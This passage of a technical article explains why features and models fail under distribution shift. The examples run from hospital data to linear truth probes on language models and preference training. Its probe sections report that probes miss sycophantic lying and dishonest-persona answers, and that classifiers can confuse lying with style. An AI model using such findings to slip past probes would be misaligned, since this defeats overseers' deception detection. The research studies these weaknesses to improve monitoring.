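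A second objection is that, in the theory, causal features do best in the worst case, while a typical new domain may be far less extreme. Nastl and Hardt agree that their results do not contradict the theory, but doubt that its assumptions hold in data of this kind. In their simulations, causal features did best only when the shift was strong and affected only the consequences of the outcome. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, cite a related argument by Salaudeen and others that many benchmarks favour standard models because the shifts in those benchmarks leave misleading correlations intact.

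In pneumonia care, a shift does break such a correlation. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. A model trained on hospital records would therefore rate asthma patients as safe to treat at home, where they would not get that care. Nastl and Hardt mention this as a case where causal reasoning may help.

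Causal features have also done better at predicting whether a language model's answers are correct. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), internal states that causally affect the model's answer predicted correctness on shifted inputs significantly better than other states did. Researchers can check such effects by changing a model's internal states directly, whereas Nastl and Hardt had to judge from the literature what causes diabetes or unemployment.

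For an analyst with a linear model, a more important limitation is that the standard models in Nastl and Hardt's comparison were tree ensembles and neural networks. The explanation they suggest for their results depends on these models being flexible. If every domain is a positive reweighting of the others, the same classifier is best in all of them, and flexible models often come close to it. This requires the weights to depend only on the inputs, so the explanation assumes covariate shift with shared support and a nearly correct model class. The two-feature example violates both assumptions.

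One result does look like a reversal. In a task about an online learning tool, the models predict whether a student solves a problem on the first attempt, and each school is a domain. Removing the feature that records which skill the problem tests, such as rounding, made predictions for new schools more accurate. The skill clearly affects the outcome, and its distribution differs greatly between the training schools and the new ones. Nastl and Hardt do not explain this result. A poor fit for skills that were rare in the training schools would produce the same pattern, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

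### What average accuracy can hide

Good average accuracy in a new domain can also hide failures on many of its cases. On standard benchmarks, models that are more accurate on training-type data are usually more accurate after a shift too. Researchers have often inferred that harmful correlations are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested this inference with a method called OODSelect:

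1. Train a large number of different models, from several hundred to 4,200 per data set, on the same training domains.
2. Record each model's accuracy on held-out data from those domains, and which cases from the new domain it classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of the new cases, of a given size, on which the correlation between the two accuracies is as low as possible.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

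For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models between performance in training and performance on the new images was 0.86 on all 71,433 images. On a subset of 55,000 of them, or 77%, it was −0.60, so models that did better in training tended to do worse on these images. The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation made up about half of the cases in a data set of online comments and 6% in a data set of drawings and photographs.

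These subsets are not simply the hardest cases, because the correlation was near zero on the cases misclassified most often. On random subsets, the correlation stayed strongly positive. The negative correlation was weaker but still present when Salaudeen and colleagues searched for subsets with one family of models and checked them with another.

A correlation does not show how much accuracy changes. If accuracy falls on 77% of the images as models improve, but rises overall, it must rise more than three times as steeply on the remaining 23%. The losses on the larger group may therefore be small. The study also compares whole models rather than feature sets, so it does not overturn Nastl and Hardt's result. It does mean that a higher average after a shift is weak evidence that a feature is harmless for most cases. The method also cannot help choose features in advance, because its search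 needs outcomes from the new domain.

### Choosing features from the inputs of each new setting

Zuo and Wang explain why causal features alone can do badly, and propose a compromise. Often some causes are missing from the data, and other features partly make up for them. In their example, an unrecorded cause $h$ and a recorded cause $c$ determine the outcome, and a proxy $v$ depends on both:

$$y = h + c + \varepsilon_y, \qquad v = h - c + \varepsilon_v.$$

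$h$, $c$ and the two noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. Unlike the gap in the braking example, this proxy contains information that the recorded cause lacks. With unlimited data, the model with $c$ alone has a mean squared error of 2, and the model with both features, $\hat y = 1.5c + 0.5v$, has an error of 1.5.

If a new setting adds noise to $v$, the error of the model with both features grows. It exceeds 2 once the added noise has a variance above 2, and then dropping the proxy is better. The variance of $v$ also rises, which the analyst can see without any outcomes. Environment-adaptive covariate selection learns from past settings how to use such signs:

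1. For each candidate set of features, fit one model to the data from all training settings together.
2. For each training setting, summarise the inputs, for instance by their means, standard deviations and correlations, and compute each model's error there.
3. Train a selector that uses the summary to choose a model, or a weighted average of models, so that the average error across settings is as low as possible.
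4. In a new setting, compute the summary from the unlabelled inputs and use the model that the selector chooses.

Zuo and Wang prove that, with enough training settings and enough cases in each, the selector does nearly as well as the best selector of its type. The proof assumes that the new setting comes from the same population as the training settings. In simulations with several kinds of shift, the selector's average error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using both features and 3.38 for using $c$ alone. If no training setting disturbed the proxy, the selector had no examples to learn from, and its error matched that of always using both features. With few training settings and very noisy outcomes, it did worse than always using both.

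The gains on real data were modest. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather features, treating each of 730 days as a setting:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 |
| Least squares, all features | 35.08 |
| Environment-adaptive selection | 33.78 |
| Coefficients that vary with the inputs' summary | 30.37 |

Invariant causal prediction rejected every subset of features, so it could only predict a constant. Unrecorded causes of cycling could explain this, but so could a nonlinear effect of temperature, because some days are warmer than others. The best method used the same summaries but adjusted every coefficient for each day instead of choosing among fixed models.

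That flexibility can be risky. Zuo and Wang predicted incomes, using US states as the settings. Both adaptive methods had errors of about 0.614, hardly better than the 0.617 for least squares. With a simpler summary, the error of the method with varying coefficients rose to 24.11 in Alaska, where the inputs were unlike those in the training states. Environment-adaptive selection had an error of 0.89 there, compared with 0.78 for least squares.

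### Different shifts with identical inputs

Zuo and Wang also show where their method must fail. Suppose one new setting adds noise with a variance of 8 to the proxy $v$, and another adds the same noise to the unrecorded cause $h$. Either change raises the variance of $v$ from 3 to 11 and leaves its covariance with $c$ at −1. The recorded inputs therefore have exactly the same distribution in both settings, but the errors of the trained models differ:

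| New setting | $c$ alone | $c$ and $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise added to $v$ | 2 | 3.5 |
| Noise added to $h$ | 10 | 3.5 |

When the noise is in $v$, the proxy has become unreliable and the analyst should drop it. When the noise is in $h$, the proxy is more useful than before, because it tracks a cause that now varies more. Any rule that uses only the inputs must make the same choice in both settings, so it is wrong in one of them. More unlabelled data, a better summary or a more flexible selector would not help.

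This cannot happen under covariate shift in the recorded features, where the outcome rule given those features is fixed. Settings with the same inputs then also have the same outcomes, so the same features are best in both. Here the rule given $c$ and $v$ changes, although $h$ and $c$ still produce the outcome in the same way. Choosing features from the inputs alone therefore relies on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the inputs. The variance of the outcomes is 11 when the noise is in $h$ and 3 when it is in $v$, so about 20 outcomes from the new setting would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart.

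Even under covariate shift, knowing the deployment inputs may not be enough to choose features if some of those inputs are outside the training support. In the two-feature example, the rules $x_1^2 + x_2$ and $x_1|x_1| + x_2$ give the same outputs on the training data. But when $x_1$ spreads to [−1, 1], including $x_1$ in the linear model from training increases the error under the first rule and reduces it under the second. In units of 1/180, the error is 121 with $x_1$ and 16 without it under the first rule, and 11 with $x_1$ and 56 without it under the second.

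## Whether more flexible models remove the problem

The linear model failed in the two-feature example because no straight line matches $x_1^2$ on both the old and the new range. A larger model class might fix this. A big enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired, and so can a polynomial of high enough degree. If the class contains a close approximation to the truth, almost none of the misfit that caused the reversal remains. Each feature's usefulness then nearly equals its intrinsic importance, which the shift in this example does not change.

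This argument is sound where training data are plentiful. It breaks down outside their range, because there the data no longer determine the function.

### Where the training data reach

Suppose the analyst cuts the range [0, 1] into $k$ equal pieces and fits a separate line to $x_1^2$ on each. By the earlier fourth-power rule, the mean squared misfit falls from 1 unit to $1/k^4$ units, where a unit is again 1/180. With four pieces, it is about 0.004 units. With enough data and enough pieces, the model is right at every input that the training data cover, and no shift within that range can make a feature harmful.

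A flexible model needs a lot of data to fit sparse regions well, though. In the version of the example where 1% of the training cases have a negative $x_1$, if there are 10,000 cases and ten pieces on each side of zero, each positive piece has about 990 cases and each negative piece about ten. Predictions for negative $x_1$ therefore have about 100 times the variance of those for positive $x_1$, and half of the deployment cases have a negative $x_1$. A quadratic curve would do much better, because the positive cases help determine its shape on the negative side, but the analyst would have to know that the true curve is quadratic.

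More flexibility also helps with proxy features. In the braking example, adding the square of speed removes the weight on the gap $v$ completely only with unlimited data, and in a finite sample some weight remains by chance. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and there are $n$ observations, sampling error adds about $4\sigma^2/n$ to the mean squared error in training and $36\sigma^2/n$ in dense traffic. The linear model with both features has a misfit of 9 units in dense traffic regardless of sample size. The larger model therefore predicts better there once $n$ exceeds roughly $720\sigma^2$, or 72 observations if $\sigma^2 = 0.1$.

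### Beyond the training data

In the original two-feature example, no training case has a negative $x_1$. Adding $x_1^2$ to the model removes the misfit, but the prediction at $x_1 = -1$ now depends on extending a curve fitted to noisy data on [0, 1].

To see how uncertain it is, replace $1$, $x_1$ and $x_1^2$ with three combinations of them that are uncorrelated on [0, 1] and have a mean square of 1: $1$, $\sqrt{3}(2x_1 - 1)$ and $\sqrt{5}(6x_1^2 - 6x_1 + 1)$. In large samples each coefficient has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the variance of the prediction is $\sigma^2/n$ times the sum of the three squares. With $x_2$ at its average, the sum is 1 + 0 + 1.25 = 2.25 at the centre of the training range and 1 + 27 + 845 = 873 at $x_1 = -1$. The same method works for higher powers:

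| Highest power of $x_1$ | Variance at $x_1 = 1/2$ | Variance at $x_1 = -1$ | Misfit at $x_1 = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1\,\sigma^2/n$ | $28\,\sigma^2/n$ | 13/6 |
| 2 | $2.25\,\sigma^2/n$ | $873\,\sigma^2/n$ | 0 |
| 3 | $2.25\,\sigma^2/n$ | $28{,}656\,\sigma^2/n$ | 0 |
| 4 | $3.5\,\sigma^2/n$ | $956{,}025\,\sigma^2/n$ | 0 |

With 1,000 observations and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the quadratic model has a standard error of 0.3 at $x_1 = -1$, far below the linear model's error of 13/6, or about 2.2. The model with powers up to 4 also contains the true function, but its standard error there is 9.8. In the centre of the training range, its standard error is only 0.02, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem.

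Even the quadratic model needs a fair amount of data before it is the best choice. Averaged over the deployment range [−1, 1], its sampling error adds $130\sigma^2/n$ to the mean squared error, compared with $4\sigma^2/n$ in training. Leaving out $x_1$ adds 16 units of error. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the quadratic model therefore beats the model with $x_2$ alone only with more than about 140 observations.

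Unlimited data would remove the sampling error but would not determine how the curve continues beyond the training range. The next table compares models that have the correct term in $x_2$ but different functions of $x_1$, all fitted with unlimited data on [0, 1]. A regression tree predicts an average of training outcomes, so its prediction stays constant beyond the edge of the data. A model made of many short line segments extends the last segment.

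| Function of $x_1$ | Training error | Error on [−1, 1] | Error on [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 1 | 121 | 241 |
| Regression tree | 0 | 18 | 456 |
| Many short lines | 0 | 18 | 36 |
| $x_1\lvert x_1\rvert$ | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| $x_1^2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None ($x_2$ alone) | 16 | 16 | 856 |

On [−1, 1], the tree and the short lines do far better than the single line, mainly because the curve happens to be flat at $x_1 = 0$. But both do slightly worse than the model without $x_1$, so a weaker reversal occurs even in models that fit the training data perfectly.

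### How neural networks extrapolate

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that outside the training data, the network's predictions soon approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent with very small steps. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost linear just outside the training range, and straight lines fitted to them had an R-squared above 0.99.

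A ReLU network can fit the curve of $x_1^2$ where it has training data and still extend it as a straight line where it has none. In experiments, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable training settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, because that function is linear in every direction from the origin.

Flexible models can also extrapolate badly when the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the training inputs surround the origin in all directions. When they restricted some features to values of one sign, or held one feature constant, errors outside the training range were much larger. A linear model needs much less varied data, because any inputs that are not exactly collinear identify its coefficients.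 Xu and colleagues connect the network's errors to misleading correlations. If a collection of photographs shows camels only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing, and the network may extrapolate wrongly to a camel on grass.

Xu and colleagues propose a remedy close to adding $x_1^2$ by hand. Networks extrapolate well when their structure or input features already contain the right nonlinearity. A two-layer network whose units square their inputs extrapolated a quadratic function well, but a four-layer one did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers. This matches the table of polynomials above, where powers beyond the second only add variance. The researchers also found that networks for processing graphs could handle larger graphs than those in training, for example when finding shortest paths, if the appropriate operations were built in.

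### Many models that fit equally well

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google drew wide attention to a related problem they called underspecification. They trained copies of the same image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies were nearly equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on corrupted images. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not show which copies were robust, so whether a developer got a robust one was partly luck.

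Both misspecification and underspecification can cause a model to score well on a test and later fail. In a misspecified class, no model fits everywhere, and more training data lead every analyst to the same wrong function. A problem is underspecified when many models fit the training data equally well and the data do not determine which of them will keep working. For example, $x_1^2$, $x_1|x_1|$, the tree and the short lines in the last table all have a training error of 0. Enlarging a model class usually fixes misspecification but risks creating underspecification.

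An analyst who has no deployment outcomes can still look for underspecification by training several models and comparing their predictions on the deployment inputs. If the predictions disagree strongly, most of the models must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models may share the same bias. In the worked example, for instance, straight lines fitted to different large samples all make nearly the same wrong prediction at $x_1 = -1$. Similarly, ReLU networks can all extend a curve as a straight line.

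### Why some features can shift more safely

Even a correctly specified flexible model predicts better under some shifts than others. In *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) studied models that add a function of one feature, drawn from a simple class such as straight lines, to a function of another, drawn from a much richer class. They showed that least squares is more resilient to shifts in the feature with the simple function than to shifts in the other.

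The usual guarantee multiplies the model's avoidable training error by the largest importance weight for the two features together. Their bound applies this joint weight only to two small quantities: the error of learning a function from the simple class alone, and roughly the square of the error of learning one from the rich class. It multiplies the rich-class error itself by the largest importance weight for the complex feature alone. If the simple feature shifts a lot, or its correlation with the complex feature no longer holds, the joint weight can be large while the weight for the complex feature stays near 1.

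As an invented example, ignoring constants, suppose the error is 0.0005 for the simple class and 0.1 for the rich class, the joint weight is 50, and the weight for the complex feature is 2. The usual bound is then about 50 × 0.1 = 5, and the new one is 50 × (0.0005 + 0.01) + 2 × 0.1, or about 0.7.

The proof has to handle correlated features, because the data may not show which function should capture an effect they share, and least squares can assign part of the complex feature's effect to the simple function. The other function can correct for this using the complex feature, so the error does little harm as long as that feature's values stay similar to those in training. The result requires the true relationship to be additive and in the model class, and the other function's class to be rich enough to make the correction. At least in its basic form, it also requires finite importance weights.

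The linear model in the two-feature example satisfies neither main condition, since it is misspecified and the importance weights are infinite. But the quadratic model, which depends on $x_1$ in a more complex way than on $x_2$, shows the same pattern. Moving $x_1$ from 1/2 to −1 raises the variance of the prediction from $2.25\sigma^2/n$ to $873\sigma^2/n$, while moving $x_2$ the same distance raises it only to about $29\sigma^2/n$.

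Simchowitz and colleagues tested the idea beyond additive models. They counted a feature as simpler if a model made fewer errors on a task involving it, such as predicting the feature itself, with no shift. In each setting they then changed the distribution of one feature at a time:

- With simulated outcomes from two random neural networks, the error rose less when the input to the simpler network shifted.
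- In photographs of water birds and land birds, accuracy at naming the type of bird fell less when the mix of backgrounds changed than when the mix of birds changed. The background was the simpler feature. A data set of satellite images gave similar results.
- For photographs of celebrities, models predicted combinations of two attributes, such as "bald or big lips". They coped better with a change in the share of bald people, the simpler attribute.
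- A simulated robot arm that learned from 1,000 expert demonstrations coped better with more varied object weights than with more varied stiffness in its joints, which was harder to model.

These results agree with the theory but test it only loosely. In the bird experiment, for example, the complex feature is also the outcome, so changing its share is label shift rather than covariate shift.

Simchowitz and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Dong and Ma on when additive models still work for new combinations of familiar values. Dong and Ma bounded the deployment error for shifts in which each feature keeps its distribution and only the joint distribution changes, as in the braking example. Their bound requires the features to be sufficiently connected in training, and they covered discrete and normally distributed features.

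### Linear probes in language models

Researchers who study language models often fit very simple models to very complex ones. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a linear classifier that uses these activations as features to predict a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. Probes could help detect when a model gives an answer that it internally represents as false, but only if they keep working on new kinds of text.

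Early truth probes often didn't. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that probes of this kind failed on simple changes such as negated statements, which led other researchers to suspect that they had learned something merely correlated with truth. More recent results vary with the kind of shift:

- *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes of a model's confidence held up fairly well on new data sets in the same domain, but not consistently when the domain changed, for instance from factual questions to mathematics.
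- In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), a probe predicted whether an attempt to steer a model's output would work. Its score (macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100) fell by about 9 to 13 points on new concepts.
- *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a case in the other direction. Probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on a broad set of exam questions than probes trained on questions from the same exam.

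The limits of linear probes do not easily explain the last result. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested that explanation more directly. They trained linear probes on a 70-billion-parameter language model, using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

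Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on each other's data. But they almost completely failed on sycophantic lying, scoring about 0.55 when the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. They also failed when the prompt told the model to act as a dishonest person, so that true statements went against what the user expected. A probe trained on data from these dishonest-person prompts scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, well below chance.

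But a single linear probe trained on all the data sets together worked well on all of them. The linear class therefore contained a good model, but training on only one kind of data had not found it, which is an example of underspecification. Each activation had 8,192 numbers, while most of the five data sets had about 1,200 statements, so many different linear probes can fit one data set perfectly. Within a single data set, truth also coincides with other properties, such as what the user expects to hear.

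Ying and colleagues predicted how well a probe would transfer by comparing it with a probe trained on the new data. Their similarity measure is, in effect, the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data, so it depends on how the new activations vary. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, while the ordinary angle between the probes, which ignores the inputs, explained 56%. As with the best linear fit, how much two linear functions differ depends on where the data lie. However, the measure cannot be used to predict transfer before labels from the new domain are available, because it requires a probe trained on them.

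In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tried to separate three explanations for poor transfer: the labels are confounded, the probes are too simple, or the language model contains no general signal. They trained probes on one set of trivia questions to detect whether a small language model's answers were correct, then tested them on two other sets.

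With ordinary labels, a probe can exploit anything that goes along with correct answers, such as their length. To prevent this, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained the probe to detect whether that word was right. Each answer appeared equally often in matching and mismatching pairs across the balanced data, so neither the answer nor the added word could predict the label alone. The table compares small neural networks trained in the two ways, by AUROC:

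| Language model | Labels | Trivia (training source) | First new set | Second new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma | balanced | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama | ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama | balanced | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen | ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | balanced | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

For Gemma and Llama, probes trained on ordinary labels do slightly or clearly better than the other probes on the training source but worse on both new sets. Both kinds of probe are neural networks of the same size, so a limited model class cannot explain this reversal. Bhandari and colleagues attribute it to confounding, but they caution that the two methods also use activations from different positions in the text, which may account for part of the difference.

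They also compared the neural networks with linear probes, using balanced labels throughout. The networks scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher on the training source for all three language models, and did better than every linear probe in five of the six tests on new data. The labels give nonlinear models an advantage, so this is not clear evidence that linear probes are too limited. As with the two coin tosses described earlier, only the combination of the added word and the answer's correctness predicts the label. A linear probe can detect whether the two match only if the language model has already computed it.

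A nonlinear probe can also bring the confounding back. If long answers are usually correct, then "True" usually matches a long answer. The balanced labels stop the probe from using length by itself but not from combining it with the added word. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may have done something like this.

In a further test on Gemma, the network received only the leading directions of variation in the activations. With 64 of the 2,304 directions, it kept 85% of its above-chance performance on the training source but only 56% on the second new set. With 16, it kept 72% on the training source but did no better than guessing on the second new set. Simplifying the inputs thus reduced performance much more on that set than on the training source.

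### When two features always occur together

Confounding is most severe when two features always occur together in the training data. Suppose all the Spanish texts are computer code and all the English texts are prose. A classifier that separates the two groups could be detecting either the language or whether the text is code, and more data of the same kind would not show which.

In 2026 researchers ran this experiment with 37 features of text and 663 pairs of them. For each pair, they trained a classifier on two of the four combinations and tested it on the other two (Spanish prose and English code in this example). They did this both with linear probes on a small language model and by fine-tuning all 1.7 billion of the model's parameters.

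Both methods consistently favored some features over others. The researchers could give each feature a single strength score, like a chess rating, and the classifier usually relied on the stronger feature of a pair. Scores estimated from the other pairs predicted which feature the classifier would rely on in 96.5% of cases for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuning. Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn a difference in style instead.

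For probes there is a simple explanation. Suppose one feature moves the average activation by a vector $a$ and the other by $b$. The two training groups then differ by $a + b$, and a strongly regularised probe points roughly in that direction. A text with the first feature and without the second differs from its opposite by $a - b$, and the probe scores this difference as

$$(a + b)\cdot(a - b) = |a|^2 - |b|^2.$$

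The probe therefore relies on whichever feature changes the activations more. Usefulness does not affect which one it relies on, because the two features are equally useful in training. Fine-tuning produced a partly different ranking of features, which the activation differences explained less well.

Confounding in the training data causes the problem here, and the training method only determines which of the two features the model relies on. The restriction to linear models is not the cause, because fine-tuning searches a far larger class of models and the two features still look equally useful in training. The ranking of the features was much the same in larger models.

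Training examples that contain only one of the two features can help. When the researchers added one of the missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, the classifiers handled the remaining combination correctly for 69% of the pairs. They tended to fail when one feature was much stronger than the other, especially for features such as lying. A classifier could still learn a wrong rule that fits all three combinations, by requiring both features or accepting either. The findings need some caution because AI agents carried out most of the work, and the lead researcher put about an 80% chance on the overall picture being right.

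### Preference training and ties

Many developers train language models on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. A common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. People may prefer responses for their quality, but other attributes, such as length, can correlate with quality in the training pairs. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much weight DPO gives these spurious features.

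They assume that the model scores a response by a weighted sum of features and that training changes the scores only a little. Consider one quality feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$. For each pair, take the preferred response's value minus the other's. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the averages of these differences, and let $\Sigma_{cc}$, $\Sigma_{ss}$ and $\Sigma_{sc}$ be their average squares and product. With unlimited data, their solution then gives the spurious feature the weight

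$$\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}^2},$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its starting point. This is a best linear fit of the kind derived earlier, with the same matrix of average products.

Moya and colleagues conclude that the spurious feature's weight is "generically" nonzero if the feature differs on average between preferred and rejected responses, or is correlated with quality. More data from the same source does not remove this weight. But under their formula, the weight is zero if $\mu_s/\mu_c = \Sigma_{sc}/\Sigma_{cc}$, which means that the feature's correlation with quality fully explains how much more of it preferred responses have. This holds if people's choices depend only on quality and follow the logistic rule that DPO assumes. The model is then correctly specified, and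 unlimited data lead to the right weights, in line with Ge and colleagues' result.

A correlation between length and quality is therefore not enough to give length a nonzero weight. The weight becomes nonzero if, for instance, the people who compare responses also prefer long ones. It can also become nonzero if their choices depend on quality in a way that the model cannot represent, because length then partly makes up for what the model misses, as a proxy did in the braking example.

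Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features, and picks the "preferred" one at random. Since the responses in each pair don't differ in quality, the model can fit the random labels well only by giving the spurious features less weight. For example, let $\Sigma_{cc} = \Sigma_{ss} = 1$, $\Sigma_{sc} = 0.5$ and $\mu_c = 0.4$. Correlation alone would then give $\mu_s = 0.2$, but suppose that $\mu_s$ is actually 0.3. The average squared spurious difference in the ties is 2, and the weights below are in units of $2/\beta$.

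| Training pairs | Weight on quality | Weight on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Preferences rebalanced so that $\mu_s = 0$ | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 70% preferences, 30% ties | 0.37 | 0.06 |

Rebalancing overshoots because it removes the average difference but leaves the correlation. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own method, which cancels the average difference in style but can leave weight that enters through the correlation between style and facts. In this case, ties shrink the unwanted weight without reversing it.

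Moya and colleagues tested tie training on a language model that chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while attributes such as building age and lobby size were merely correlated with quality in the training data. Ordinary DPO chose the better hotel in 92% of cases like those in training, 74% when the correlation disappeared and 64% when it reversed. Tie training also scored 92% on cases like those in training, but 83% when the correlation disappeared and 87% when it reversed.

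The most likely cause is confounding in the training pairs, combined with an objective that rewards any feature that helps predict the preferred response. Using a more flexible model did not prevent the problem. In a separate simulation, a neural network trained by ordinary DPO was only about 25% accurate when the correlation reversed, and adding more pairs of the same kind did not help. Adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses, raised its accuracy to about 70%. All these experiments used artificial data in which the researchers knew which responses were equally good. In practice someone has to judge that, and a judge who favours long responses may call two responses equal when the longer one is worse.

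Some ties are much more informative than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally. The paper recommends training first on ordinary preferences, then selecting the ties whose two responses the model scores most differently. Under its assumptions about how the ties vary, this is the best selection that uses only the model's scores. In the paper's experiments, this method needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce reliance on spurious features by about the same amount.
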